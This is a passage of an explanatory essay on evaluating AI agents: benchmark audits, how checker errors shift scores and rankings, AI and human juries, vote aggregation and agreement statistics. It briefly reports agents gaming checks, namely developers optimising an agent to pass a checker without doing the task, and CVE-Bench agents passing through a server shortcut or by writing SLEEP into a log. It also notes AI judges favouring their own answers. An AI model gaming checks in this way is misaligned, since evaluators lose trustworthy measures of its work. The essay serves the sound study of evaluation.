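The auditor also made mistakes. When people checked 56 of its major findings, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. If the 73% applied to every flagged task, the share with major faults would fall from about 26% to 19%. But the auditor missed faults too. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, which tests agents on command-line work, had independently fixed 21 faults of the kinds the auditor was meant to find. It found 14 of them, even with access to records of agents' runs. Around a quarter seems plausible, but I wouldn't put much weight on the exact number.

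The low rate for mathematics probably understates the error rate for the hardest problems, given what happened with FrontierMath. An auditor can spot an ambiguous question by reading it, but may have to solve a research-level problem to find out that its answer is wrong.

Epoch AI has also started reviewing other groups' benchmarks. It announced the project in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, on October 8 (Stewart, 2026) and reported four new reviews there two weeks later (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Epoch graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and didn't have enough information to judge four others.

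### How checker errors change a score

The earlier formula for a scorer's errors is easier to work with in slightly different letters. If *a* is still the agent's true accuracy, *t* is the share of good runs that the checker passes, and *f* is now the share of bad runs that it passes, then

observed accuracy = *a* · *t* + (1 − *a*) · *f*

If 80 of 100 runs are good, and the checker passes 90% of the good runs and 10% of the bad ones, it passes 72 good runs and 2 bad ones. The observed accuracy is 74%, six points too low. But the same checker would overrate a weak agent that is right 20% of the time, giving it 18% + 8% = 26%. A perfect agent would score 90%, one that always fails would score 10%, and a true difference of 10 points between two agents would appear as 8.

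Solving the formula for *a* gives

*a* = (observed accuracy − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

and here (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.80, the true accuracy. This works as long as the checker passes good runs more often than bad ones.

The shop has to estimate *t* and *f* by having people check some runs carefully. Suppose these people identify 50 good runs, and the checker passes 45 of them. The best estimate of *t* is 0.9, but the Wilson interval runs from about 0.79 to 0.96. The corrected accuracy would be 93% if *t* were 0.79 and 74% if it were 0.96. The shop would learn more by finding out why the checker failed the other five good runs and fixing the checker.

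If *t* and *f* are the same for every agent, checker errors shrink the differences between agents but don't change their order, apart from chance. The order can change if the checker treats some agents' work differently. Suppose one agent is right 80% of the time and makes refunds in the usual way, so the checker passes 90% of its good runs. A second agent is right 85% of the time but often splits a refund into two payments. The customer gets the right amount, but the checker rejects many of these refunds and passes only 80% of the agent's good runs. If the checker passes 10% of bad runs for both, the scores are:

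- first agent: 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 74%
- second agent: 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 69.5%

The better agent now appears to be 4.5 points worse. A smaller difference in *t* could also reverse the ranking, since the second agent would fall behind if the checker passed fewer than about 85% of its good runs. False passes can distort a ranking too, because an agent whose developers optimise it against a checker may learn to pass the check without doing the task.

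Faulty tasks affect rankings more when agents' scores are close. Wang and colleagues recalculated the SWE-bench Verified rankings after removing every task in which their auditor had found a fault. The top three systems kept their places, but one system rose eight places and another fell eight. When they removed only the tasks with major faults, most systems moved by no more than two places. The coding agent Warp, originally 11th, rose to 4th in the first recalculation and fell to 15th in the second. The top 15 systems in the first revised ranking had originally scored between 74.8% and 79.2%, so small changes were enough to reorder them.

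The ranking on Terminal-Bench 2.0 was more stable. In *Benchmarks as Software*, the benchmark's maintainers report faults in 28 of its 89 tasks. After the repairs, scores rose by up to 12 points, but the order of 19 agents hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order). A repair like this could still reverse a lead of two or three points, though probably not a large one.

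### Who approves the answer key?

Panels of people usually decide whether a reference answer is right and whether a test is fair. To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems, and it kept 500. According to Epoch AI, 93 developers took part in total. The later audit had at least six engineers review each task, and it rejected 82 that the original panels had approved. The SWE-Bench Pro audit used five engineers per task.

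Ground-truth scoring depends on something like a jury that judges the task instead of the agent's work. Because this jury decides in advance, it can take its time and run the code, and anyone who disagrees can point to a specific test.

Even careful panels can miss errors. According to *Every benchmark is broken*, reviewers spent an average of three hours on each Terminal-Bench 2 task, and 28 of the 89 tasks still needed repairs. More reviewers may help, but OpenAI's auditors also had a better idea of where to look. Unlike the original panels, they had seen which tasks a capable model kept failing.

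Reviewers can also disagree about what counts as a broken task. A strict test may seem unfair to one engineer and reasonable to another who thinks a good programmer would have followed the project's conventions. This may partly explain why OpenAI's engineers found 249 broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro while its AI-assisted review found 200.

### Finding and fixing the faults

Moritz Hardt, who wrote a new book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but not beyond repair, according to Quanta Magazine's profile of him, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Many of the faults described here can be fixed, and some are easy to find.

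An easy way to find errors in a checker is to run agents whose scores are predictable. An agent that does nothing should fail nearly everything, and so should one that lists every possible answer. A known correct solution should always pass. Surprising results can also reveal errors. While testing CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, Zhu and colleagues noticed that agents always passed one kind of attack. The agents could reach the target server through a shortcut. Another CVE-Bench check looked for the command SLEEP in a database log, so an agent could pass by writing the word anywhere, even if the command never ran. That check overstated performance by 32.5 points.

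Evaluators can also look for questions on which several models agree on an answer that differs from the key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, an older multiple-choice test. They found wrong keys in 63 of 69 disputed questions. That's only about 1% of the questions tested, but this method can't catch errors that the models share. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* describes a method that combines statistics with an AI reviewer, and up to 84% of the questions it flags are faulty. OpenAI found that better models make such searches much easier, because they can read tests, code and failed attempts on a scale that used to be impractical.

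Repairing a task can be simple. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists three kinds of fault the maintainers fixed: outside resources that had changed, time or computing limits that were too tight, and instructions that didn't match the tests. One task relied on a live YouTube video, so the maintainers stored a copy with the task. After the repairs, agents had solved every task at least once. The largest score gain reported in Terminal-Bench (2026) was 12.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code.

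Terminal-Bench's maintainers now treat the benchmark like software that needs regular updates. Version 4.0 fixed 19 tasks and removed 8, including two that had public solutions and two that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. Evaluators have to rerun agents after such changes. If an agent scored 70% on the old version and its successor scores 78% on the new one, the successor may not be any better, because the repairs could explain the difference.

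Repairs can also bias scores. If maintainers investigate only failed runs, they will loosen strict tests and overlook weak ones, so scores will tend to rise. The repairs to CVE-Bench lowered scores because Zhu and colleagues also looked for false passes. The shop should therefore read some of the runs its checker passed, as well as those it failed.

Fixing the tests doesn't remove contamination, since a model trained on the answers can still reproduce them. The alternative is to write new tasks and keep them private. OpenAI gives its own GDPval as an example. Experts write its tasks privately, and trained reviewers grade the results. This avoids having a program reject good work over a function's name, but it costs much more, and people again have to judge every piece of work.

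## How does a jury turn opinions into a score?

The shop has a reference answer for the refund but not for the letter. To score the letter with a jury, it must choose the jurors, what to show them, what to ask them and how to combine their answers. Any of these choices can change the letter's score.

### Choosing the jurors

Jurors can be experts in the task, people who will use the results, or AI models. The shop's experienced staff know what a letter can promise. Customers are better judges of whether a letter makes sense to someone who has never read the refund policy. If the two groups would score letters differently, the shop has to decide whose opinion it wants to measure.

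The shop can afford to have AI jurors read every letter, but their verdicts are useful only if they predict what staff or customers would think of the letters. The shop therefore needs some human verdicts to compare with the AI jurors' verdicts.

### What the jurors see

Even if the shop shows jurors the transcript and the database record as well as the letter, it may leave out something important. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) explains that an AI juror working from a fixed set of material can't look for missing evidence before giving its verdict. The shop could instead make the juror an agent too, with tools to open files or query the database.

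An earlier paper with the same title, *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), tested this on agents that write AI software. Three human experts decided separately whether each agent had met each of 365 requirements, then debated their differences until they reached a consensus. For an agent called OpenHands, an ordinary AI judge agreed with the consensus on 60% of the requirements, and a judge with tools agreed on 90%. The experts' first verdicts matched the consensus 86% of the time on average, and their majority vote matched it 94% of the time. The experts' figures are probably a little high, because the same three people produced the consensus.

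Most of the judge's improvement came from finding and reading the right files. A judge that only answered the question agreed with the consensus on 65% of the requirements. Adding a map of the project raised this to 76%, then letting the judge read files raised it to 82%, and letting it find the files that a requirement referred to raised it to 90%. A memory of earlier verdicts made the judge worse, because one mistake led to others.

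The experts spent 86.5 hours on the work, which would cost about $1,300 at $15 an hour. The judge with tools took two hours and cost $31. Experts usually charge more than $15 an hour, so the saving could be larger.

A juror can also test an agent directly. In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), the AI juror enters a simulated world as one of its characters and creates situations that test the agent. It might ask "can you grab me a coffee?" and then watch whether the agent fetches one or only promises to. The shop's juror could pose as a customer who mixes up the kettle and the toaster.

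### Asking for a verdict

The shop could ask jurors whether the letter is good enough to send. A yes or no is easy to act on, but it doesn't distinguish a barely acceptable letter from an excellent one. The shop could instead ask them to score the letter on a rubric, or show them two letters and ask which is better.

A rubric for the letter might give up to 3 points for explaining the refund correctly, 3 for saying when the money will arrive, 2 for an apology that doesn't blame the customer and 2 for being easy to read. This shows the shop why a letter lost points and fixes how much each quality counts. A pleasant letter that names the toaster instead of the kettle could still get 7 out of 10, so the shop might give no points unless the explanation is correct.

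At the research institute RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of using a rubric with an AI judge. They used four kinds of work that experts had already scored: school essays, chatbots' responses to harmful requests, answers to biology questions, and runs in which agents tried to order DNA. The table shows how far GPT-4.1's scores were from the experts' on average, as a percentage of the scale. (They did not test every method on every kind of work.)

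| How the judge used the rubric | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole rubric at once | 13.4% | 9.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
| Read a more detailed rubric that an AI model had written from the original | 13.1% | 43.6% | 12.9% | 13.3% |
| Judged each item separately | – | – | 14.4% | 8.6% |
| Scored criteria that an AI model had extracted and software had weighted | 13.6% | 23.5% | – | – |
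| Followed instructions that software had tuned on synthetic examples | 20.2% | 46.9% | 12.2% | 18.8% |

The simplest method was the best or nearly the best in every column. The more elaborate ones sometimes did badly, perhaps because extra detail added noise or the synthetic examples didn't resemble the real work. But judging items separately helped some smaller models. On the biology answers, it cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26% to 16%.

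Dev and colleagues also report that the simple method reduced errors by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with weaker AI judges using the same rubric. Since the rubric was the same, this is evidence for choosing a better model. They didn't test any judge without a rubric, so we can't tell from their results how much a rubric helps.

### Mean or median?

Suppose five jurors mark the letter out of 10, and the shop sends any letter that scores at least 7. Four jurors give it 7, 7, 8 and 8, and the fifth gives it 1. The mean is 31/5 = 6.2, so the shop would hold the letter back. The median, the middle mark when the marks are in order, is 7, so the shop would send it.

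With the other four marks fixed, the fifth juror can move the mean from 6 to 8, but can only move the median between 7 and 8. This makes the median safer if the juror misread the scale. But if the fifth juror was the only one to notice that the letter promises a refund on the wrong order, that juror's 1 is the most useful mark, and the median hides it. The shop should find out why a juror gave an extreme mark before deciding how to treat it.

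A mark outside the scale can distort the score much more. If a software error turned the fifth mark into 1,000, the mean would be 206 and the median would be 8. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, prove that a single corrupted juror can shift a mean without limit, however many other jurors there are. They recommend the geometric median, which extends the median to jurors who each give several marks, such as one for tone and one for clarity. It is the point with the smallest total distance from all the jurors' sets of marks.

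To test this, Acharya and colleagues corrupted some of the marks from juries of three AI models. In the most dramatic case, they replaced 40% of the marks on a 0–4 scale with values that could fall far outside that range. The typical error was about 4,951 with the mean and 9.2 with the geometric median, so even the median's score was useless. At that rate of corruption, at least two of the three jurors' marks are corrupted about 35% of the time, and a median then offers little protection.

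The shop could prevent these huge errors by rejecting any mark outside the scale, and the choice of average would then matter much less. When Acharya and colleagues replaced 30% of the marks with random extremes that stayed on the scale, one jury's error was about 1.45 with the mean and 1.18 with the geometric median. When they replaced marks with zeros, the two methods differed by at most 0.3. When they left the marks unchanged, the geometric median did slightly worse than the mean, with errors up to 6.4% larger.

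Scoring software may record a false zero when it can't read an AI juror's answer. Such failures affected 0.6% of marks on one dataset, but 33% of the smallest model's marks on another. Asking the juror again is a better solution than any kind of average.

### Counting and weighting votes

If jurors give only a pass or a fail, the shop can take a majority vote. Suppose each of five jurors passes 90% of good letters and 20% of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent. A majority would pass about 99% of the good letters and 6% of the bad ones.

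*Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), which studies AI juries that check database code, uses a stricter rule that accepts work only if every juror accepts it. For the shop, this would let through about 0.03% of bad letters but would also stop 41% of the good ones. That might be worthwhile if a person can check the rejected letters. Jurors often make the same mistakes, so in practice more bad letters would get through under either rule.

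The shop can also give more weight to the votes of more accurate jurors. If a juror is right with probability *p*, and jurors' mistakes are independent, the ideal weight is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A juror who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, while one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The more accurate juror would outvote the other four jurors combined if each of them were right 60% of the time.

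The shop rarely knows *p*, but the Dawid-Skene method, published in 1979, can estimate it from the votes alone. A simple version starts with the majority verdict on each letter and measures how often each juror agrees with them. It then recalculates the verdicts, giving more weight to the jurors who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the results settle. The full method separately estimates how often each juror passes a bad letter and how often they fail a good one.

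The weakness of this approach is that it uses agreement as evidence of accuracy. If three AI jurors all wrongly prefer long letters, they will often agree with one another. The method may then rate them as the best jurors and give less weight to the two that were right.

### Comparing work in pairs

In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, human jurors compare finished pieces of work. The test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and real estate. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task would take an expert about seven hours.

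OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, and other professionals in each field graded the results. Each grader received the original request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked them and explained the ranking. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Every model attempted each task three times, and three graders compared each attempt with a human expert's work. Each model's score is based on 1,980 comparisons (220 × 3 × 3). The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of them.

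Removing the labels didn't completely hide where the work came from. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Presentation also influenced the verdicts. Claude was particularly good at layout and GPT-5 at accuracy, but a single choice between two pieces of work reflects both layout and accuracy. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work and formatting more carefully, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

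The study also measured how closely graders agreed. Two verdicts on the same comparison counted as 100% agreement if they matched, 50% if one was a tie and the other chose a winner, and 0% if they chose opposite winners. Human experts averaged 70.8% agreement with one another. An automated grader built on GPT-5 averaged 65.7% agreement with the experts.

These figures look better than they are, because graders who chose at random would score at least 50%. A common correction is

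(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

which gives 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If chance agreement is 50%, the experts get about 0.42 and the automated grader about 0.31. The automated grader is therefore further behind than the 5-point gap suggests. It also agreed less with experts about the work of strong OpenAI models, possibly because it favours work like its own. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 tasks that it couldn't grade reliably, some of which needed internet access, and they still recommend human graders.

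### Turning choices into a ranking

GDPval can use simple win rates because every model faces the same human work. If the shop compared several agents' letters with one another, an agent could get a high win rate just by facing weak rivals. The Bradley-Terry model corrects for this by estimating a strength for each agent. If one agent has strength *s* and its rival has strength *r*, the probability that a juror prefers the first agent's letter is

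1 / (1 + e^(*r* − *s*))

Suppose jurors prefer agent A's letters to B's 75% of the time, and B's to C's 75% of the time. Each result implies a difference in strength of about 1.1, so A is about 2.2 ahead of C and should win 90% of their direct comparisons. The shop can therefore rank agents without comparing every pair. With real data, a computer finds the strengths that best fit all the jurors' choices. The data company Scale AI counts a tie as half a win in this calculation.

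The strengths won't fit well if jurors also tend to prefer C's letters to A's. This can happen if they care about warmth in one comparison and clarity in another.

Leaderboards often convert the strengths to the Elo scale used in chess. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. Only the differences matter, so the evaluator has to fix one rating as a reference point. In its own version of GDPval, Artificial Analysis has a panel of AI judges compare models on the 220 tasks and sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). An agent rated 1700 should beat that model 64% of the time, but a client might reject both agents' work. An earlier version was easier to interpret in this respect because, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, it set human experts' work at about 1000.

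An evaluator can also adjust the ranking for style. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a chatbot ranking that corrects for the length and formatting of answers and for loading time. Correcting for length makes sense if jurors are too easily impressed by long answers. For the shop's letter, though, being short may be a real advantage, and the correction could remove the credit for it.

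In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues add juror weights to the Bradley-Terry model. Their method estimates both the ranking and each AI juror's reliability from the pairwise choices alone. On tests of generated text, it consistently did better than methods that average the jurors equally. The jurors it rated as more reliable also made fewer contradictory choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

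### The first AI panel

The usual starting point for AI juries is the Panel of LLM (large language model) Evaluators. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed it as an alternative to GPT-4, then the most common AI judge. The panel combined three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The researchers expected a mixed panel to reduce the bias that arises when a model judges its own answers.

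Verga and colleagues tested the panel in three settings:

- **Simple factual questions**, from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The jurors saw the known answer and voted on whether the model's answer was correct.
- **Questions that take several searches to answer**, from Bamboogle and HotpotQA. The jurors again had the known answer.
- **Open-ended requests**, using 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The jurors compared each answer with one from GPT-4 on a five-point scale, and the panel's score was the mean.

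This makes six datasets if HotpotQA counts twice. The first two settings were really ground-truth scoring, and the jurors gave opinions only in the Chatbot Arena test.

The table compares the panel with GPT-4 and with the panel's best member. For the factual questions, the figures are Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with human graders using the correction for chance given above. For Chatbot Arena, they are correlations with the ranking from users' votes.

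| Test | Panel | GPT-4 | Best single member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.763 | 0.627 | 0.749 (Haiku) |
| TriviaQA | 0.906 | 0.841 | 0.902 (Command R) |
| HotpotQA | 0.867 | 0.830 | 0.873 (Haiku) |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.917 | 0.817 | 0.883 (Haiku and GPT-3.5) |

The panel beat GPT-4 every time, but it was only slightly better than its best member, except on HotpotQA, where it was slightly worse. A panel is still useful if the evaluator doesn't know in advance which model will be the best judge.

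As a judge on Natural Questions, GPT-4 scored 0.627, lower than a simple text search for the known answer, which scored 0.651. GPT-4's low score was partly due to its instructions. When Verga and colleagues told it not to overthink the question, its score rose to 0.725, which removed most of the panel's lead.

The evidence on bias is more favourable to the panel. On Bamboogle, each panel member rated its own answers more generously than the other judges did. On the harder HotpotQA questions, Verga and colleagues compared each judge's accuracy figures for different models with the human graders' figures. The differences had a standard deviation of 2.2 for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

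The panel was also seven to eight times cheaper than GPT-4. Running all three models cost $1.25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. The saving came from using small models, and any one of them would have been cheaper still. Extra jurors are worth paying for only if they add information, and they add less when they make the same mistakes, as AI models often do. Kohli (2026) found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that nine AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

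## What is a jury measuring when competent people disagree?

Three of the shop's five jurors pass the customer letter and two fail it, so under majority voting the shop sends it. The meaning of the 3-to-2 split depends on whether the shop is using the vote to estimate a fact that jurors sometimes get wrong, the standard of a particular expert or institution, or the spread of opinion in a population.

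### Three readings of the same vote

Whether the letter promises something the refund policy forbids is a question of fact, so some of the jurors must be mistaken. Suppose half of all letters contain such a promise, and each juror is right 80% of the time and errs independently. A 3-to-2 majority is then right 80% of the time, the same as a single juror, because two votes on each side cancel out. A unanimous vote of five would be right 99.9% of the time.

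Larger juries help with facts because independent mistakes tend to cancel. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* gives the best-known example, which Francis Galton reported in 1907. Hundreds of people at a livestock competition guessed the weight of an ox that weighed 1,198 pounds, and their average guess was 1,197 pounds.

The shop may instead want letters that meet the standard of its head of customer service. The vote is then a forecast of that manager's decision. If the manager is one of the two jurors who failed the letter, it fails, whatever the other four think. If the manager isn't on the jury, the shop needs to know how often the jury's past votes matched the manager's decisions. Adding jurors may not help, because if they are all more lenient about apologies than the manager, a bigger jury will make the same wrong forecast more consistently.

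The shop may instead want to know whether customers would find the third paragraph considerate or tiresome. Jurors can disagree about this without any of them being wrong. If they are a random sample of customers, the vote suggests that about 60% of customers would approve, but the Wilson interval runs from 23% to 88%. If 60 out of 100 customers approved, the interval would shrink to 50%–69%, but the split would stay at about 60 to 40 however many people the shop asked.

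"Accuracy" has its literal meaning only for the question of fact. The shop can say that 90% of the agent's letters describe the policy correctly, and anyone with the policy can check. For the other two questions, the shop has to say whose approval it is counting, because "the head of customer service would approve 82% of the letters" and "most of our customers would approve 82% of the letters" could refer to very different sets of letters.

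Kucharski describes GoEmotions, a dataset that researchers from Google, Stanford and Amazon built by asking people to tag 58,000 Reddit comments with emotions. One comment was "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Five people gave five different answers, and the only tag that two of them shared was "approval". The researchers kept any tag with at least two votes, so "approval" became the official answer even though three of the five hadn't chosen it. A language model trained on the official answers later matched them better than 87% of the human raters did. Kucharski argues that the model had at best learned the researchers' rule for combining tags, so its score isn't evidence of superhuman skill at reading emotions.

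### Should evaluators average disagreement away?

Evaluators have traditionally treated disagreement as noise. People get tired, misread instructions and click the wrong button, and a majority vote or an average removes much of the resulting error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends clear guidelines, practice rounds and short tasks to make such mistakes less common. Evaluators also have a practical reason to want a single verdict, since the shop must either send the letter or not.

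The opposing argument is that disagreement is informative and a majority vote discards it. Suppose two agents write letters to a shop's customers. Every letter from the first annoys 5% of customers, and every letter from the second annoys 30%. A large enough jury of customers would pass every letter, so both agents would score 100%, although the second annoys six times as many people. Reporting the average share of approving votes would show the difference, 95% against 70%. But the average doesn't show whether the same customers dislike every letter, in which case the shop could write to them in another style.

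*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) traces this argument through earlier research on labelling text. Aroyo and Welty proposed that disagreement often comes from real ambiguity in the material. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski then studied people's judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, and found disagreement that persisted as they collected more ratings and that careless mistakes alone could not explain. Xu and Jurgens (2026) write in *Beyond Consensus* that researchers increasingly model the disagreement instead of removing it.

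Experts disagree in this way too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust et al., 2026), three certified psychiatrists practised with a rubric for 90 minutes, then rated 360 AI replies to invented users with mental health problems. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy and the likelihood of harm. Only about 27% of the variation in their scores came from differences between the replies. The rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from random error.

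The sharpest disagreement was over whether replies made the limits of an AI clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 for this, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

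Their average mark is 3, which neither of them would have given. More raters would make the average more repeatable. If one rater's scores have reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.27, the combined rating of three psychiatrists has a reliability of 0.53, and eleven psychiatrists would raise it to 0.80. But the combined rating would still be a compromise between incompatible rules about what an AI should say, and Jafari and colleagues doubt that it would match any psychiatrist's real clinical judgment.

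The 27% may make the disagreement look worse than it was. If most of the replies were about equally good, the psychiatrists had little real difference to detect. Their marks for the same reply typically lay about half a point from the average, which is not very large on a five-point scale. Still, the study gives a good reason to have jurors explain their marks before the marks are averaged.

Caban instead concludes from the same study that the qualities were not defined well enough to measure. This seems at least partly right for the dispute about limits. An evaluator could ask whether the reply states that it comes from an AI, which anyone can check. Whoever runs the service would then have to decide whether to require that statement. The psychiatrists might still disagree with that decision, but their marks would no longer mix whether the statement is present with whether it should be.

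### Which tasks suit which approach?

Kraus and Kroll place labelling tasks on a range similar to the one from the refund to the style of the letter. At one end, disagreement is about content that anyone can observe, and it is a mistake to correct. In the middle, guidelines can reduce disagreement but not remove it. At the other end, judgments draw on people's own experience and beliefs, so the evaluator should choose jurors who represent the people whose opinion matters and report the spread of the jurors' answers.

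Forcing raters to agree on subjective judgments can backfire. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about UCLA researchers who wrote detailed rules for classifying violence on television. Their raters agreed well, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

An agreement rate doesn't show why jurors disagree. The experts in GDPval agreed about 71% of the time, and their disagreements could come from slips, differing standards or both. The shop can learn more by giving jurors the same letters again a month later. Jurors who reverse their own verdicts are adding noise. If two jurors disagree and both repeat their verdicts, they probably have different standards.

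Some disagreement comes from the answer form. A juror who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable has to pick one if the form allows only one, so two jurors who both see a letter as borderline can appear to disagree. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show that forcing a single answer can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong AI judge. They compared five commercial models as judges of toxic language. The model that ranked best by the usual method, agreement with a single human label, performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for several reasonable answers. They suggest letting raters tick every answer they find reasonable. On a yes-or-no question, adding "maybe" serves the same purpose.

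When a question has a right answer, an evaluator can still avoid treating a close vote as certain. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) estimates each rater's typical errors, much as the Dawid-Skene method does, then gives partial credit. A letter with a 70% chance of being good scores 0.7 instead of 1. Losing one juror can turn a 3-to-2 vote into a tie, but it usually changes partial credit less abruptly. In the paper's tests, agents' rankings were more stable under this method than under majority voting. The method assumes that every piece of work has a hidden correct level of quality, so it suits questions of fact better than questions of customers' taste.

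### Agreement beyond chance

Two jurors can agree on most letters without agreeing on which letters are bad. Say that each reads the same 100 letters and passes 90, and that they give the same verdict on 80. If they had handed out their passes at random, they would have agreed on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of the letters. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement, using the same correction as for the GDPval graders:

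κ = (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ −0.11

So 80% agreement is slightly worse than chance here. The full counts show why:

| | Second juror passes | Second juror fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First juror passes** | 80 | 10 |
| **First juror fails** | 10 | 0 |

Each juror failed ten letters, with no overlap. Random verdicts would produce one shared failure on average and none about a third of the time, so the minus sign means little. But if the shop hired these jurors to catch bad letters, it has no evidence that they are looking for the same faults.

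Kappa depends heavily on how common passes are. If each juror had passed half the letters and they had again agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.60. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes this as the kappa paradox, in which kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa, estimates chance agreement differently and gives about 0.76 for the jurors in the table, because they agree that most letters are fine. Kappa is the more useful warning when the goal is to catch rare bad letters. Publishing the four counts would be better than publishing either number alone.

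Other statistics suit other kinds of jury. This table combines advice from James and Caban:

| The jury's marks | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| The same two jurors pass or fail every letter | Cohen's kappa |
| Three or more jurors pass or fail each letter, always the same number | Fleiss' kappa |
| Jurors use an ordered scale, such as 1 to 5 | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Some marks are missing, or the number of jurors varies | Krippendorff's alpha |
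| Jurors give numerical scores, such as marks out of 100 | Intraclass correlation |

Fleiss' kappa extends the chance correction to larger juries, and it also works when different people judge different letters. On a 1-to-5 scale, though, it treats a disagreement between a 4 and a 5 as no less serious than one between a 1 and a 5. Krippendorff's alpha can give larger gaps more weight. It equals 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance.

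An intraclass correlation, like the psychiatrists' 27%, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the pieces of work. It has several versions, and evaluators should say which one they used. Some measure the reliability of a single juror's scores, and others measure the reliability of the whole jury's average, which is always higher if the jurors agree at all. The versions also differ on whether a constant gap counts as disagreement. If one juror always marks two points lower than another, they rank the letters identically. But if the shop sends every letter that scores at least 7, it needs a version that counts the gap.

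### More letters or more jurors?

A shop that can afford 1,000 ratings could have one juror rate each of 1,000 letters, or 20 jurors rate each of 50 letters. Korn and Welty of Google describe simulations of this choice in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026). They conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that evaluators often need more than ten.

A small jury can easily miss a minority view. If 30% of customers would find a letter tiresome, a jury of three customers will include nobody who finds it tiresome about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). With ten customers, the chance falls to about 3%.

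Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) based the simulations in *Forest vs Tree* on real ratings of material such as toxic comments and chatbot conversations. One simulated model answered just as people did, and the other was slightly worse. They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with up to 500 raters per item, and recorded when a statistical test could tell the models apart.

The best number of raters per item depended on how the evaluator compared the models with people. For toxic comments, matching the majority label worked best with one rater per comment and took 2,500 ratings. Comparing the full spread of answers took only 1,000 ratings, but with 120 raters per comment. Across the datasets, one or two raters were often best for majority labels, so the advice to use more than ten applies mainly to evaluators who care about the spread. There were exceptions, such as a set of tweets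 with 12 possible labels, where even majority labels worked best with 100 raters per tweet.

A budget of 1,000 ratings with 120 raters per comment covers only about eight comments. That was enough to separate two simulated models, but eight letters could hardly represent all the complaints a shop receives. The shop would probably do better with 20 or 30 customers per letter and a wider range of letters, even if that made the statistical test slightly weaker.

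These simulations treated every rating as coming from a new person. In practice, one juror reads many letters, and a strict juror is strict about all of them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this in new simulations, using datasets that record who gave each rating. For toxic comments, comparing models on majority labels took 2,500 ratings instead of 500. For chatbot conversations, the best number of raters per conversation rose from one to 40. Relying on one juror per letter is therefore riskier than it first seemed, especially if the same juror reads every letter.

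Both studies are simulations in which the weaker model's extra errors are random. A real agent might make the same mistake repeatedly, which could be easier or harder for a jury to notice than random errors. The researchers who ran the original simulations could not afford to collect new ratings to test their advice.

### What evaluators report

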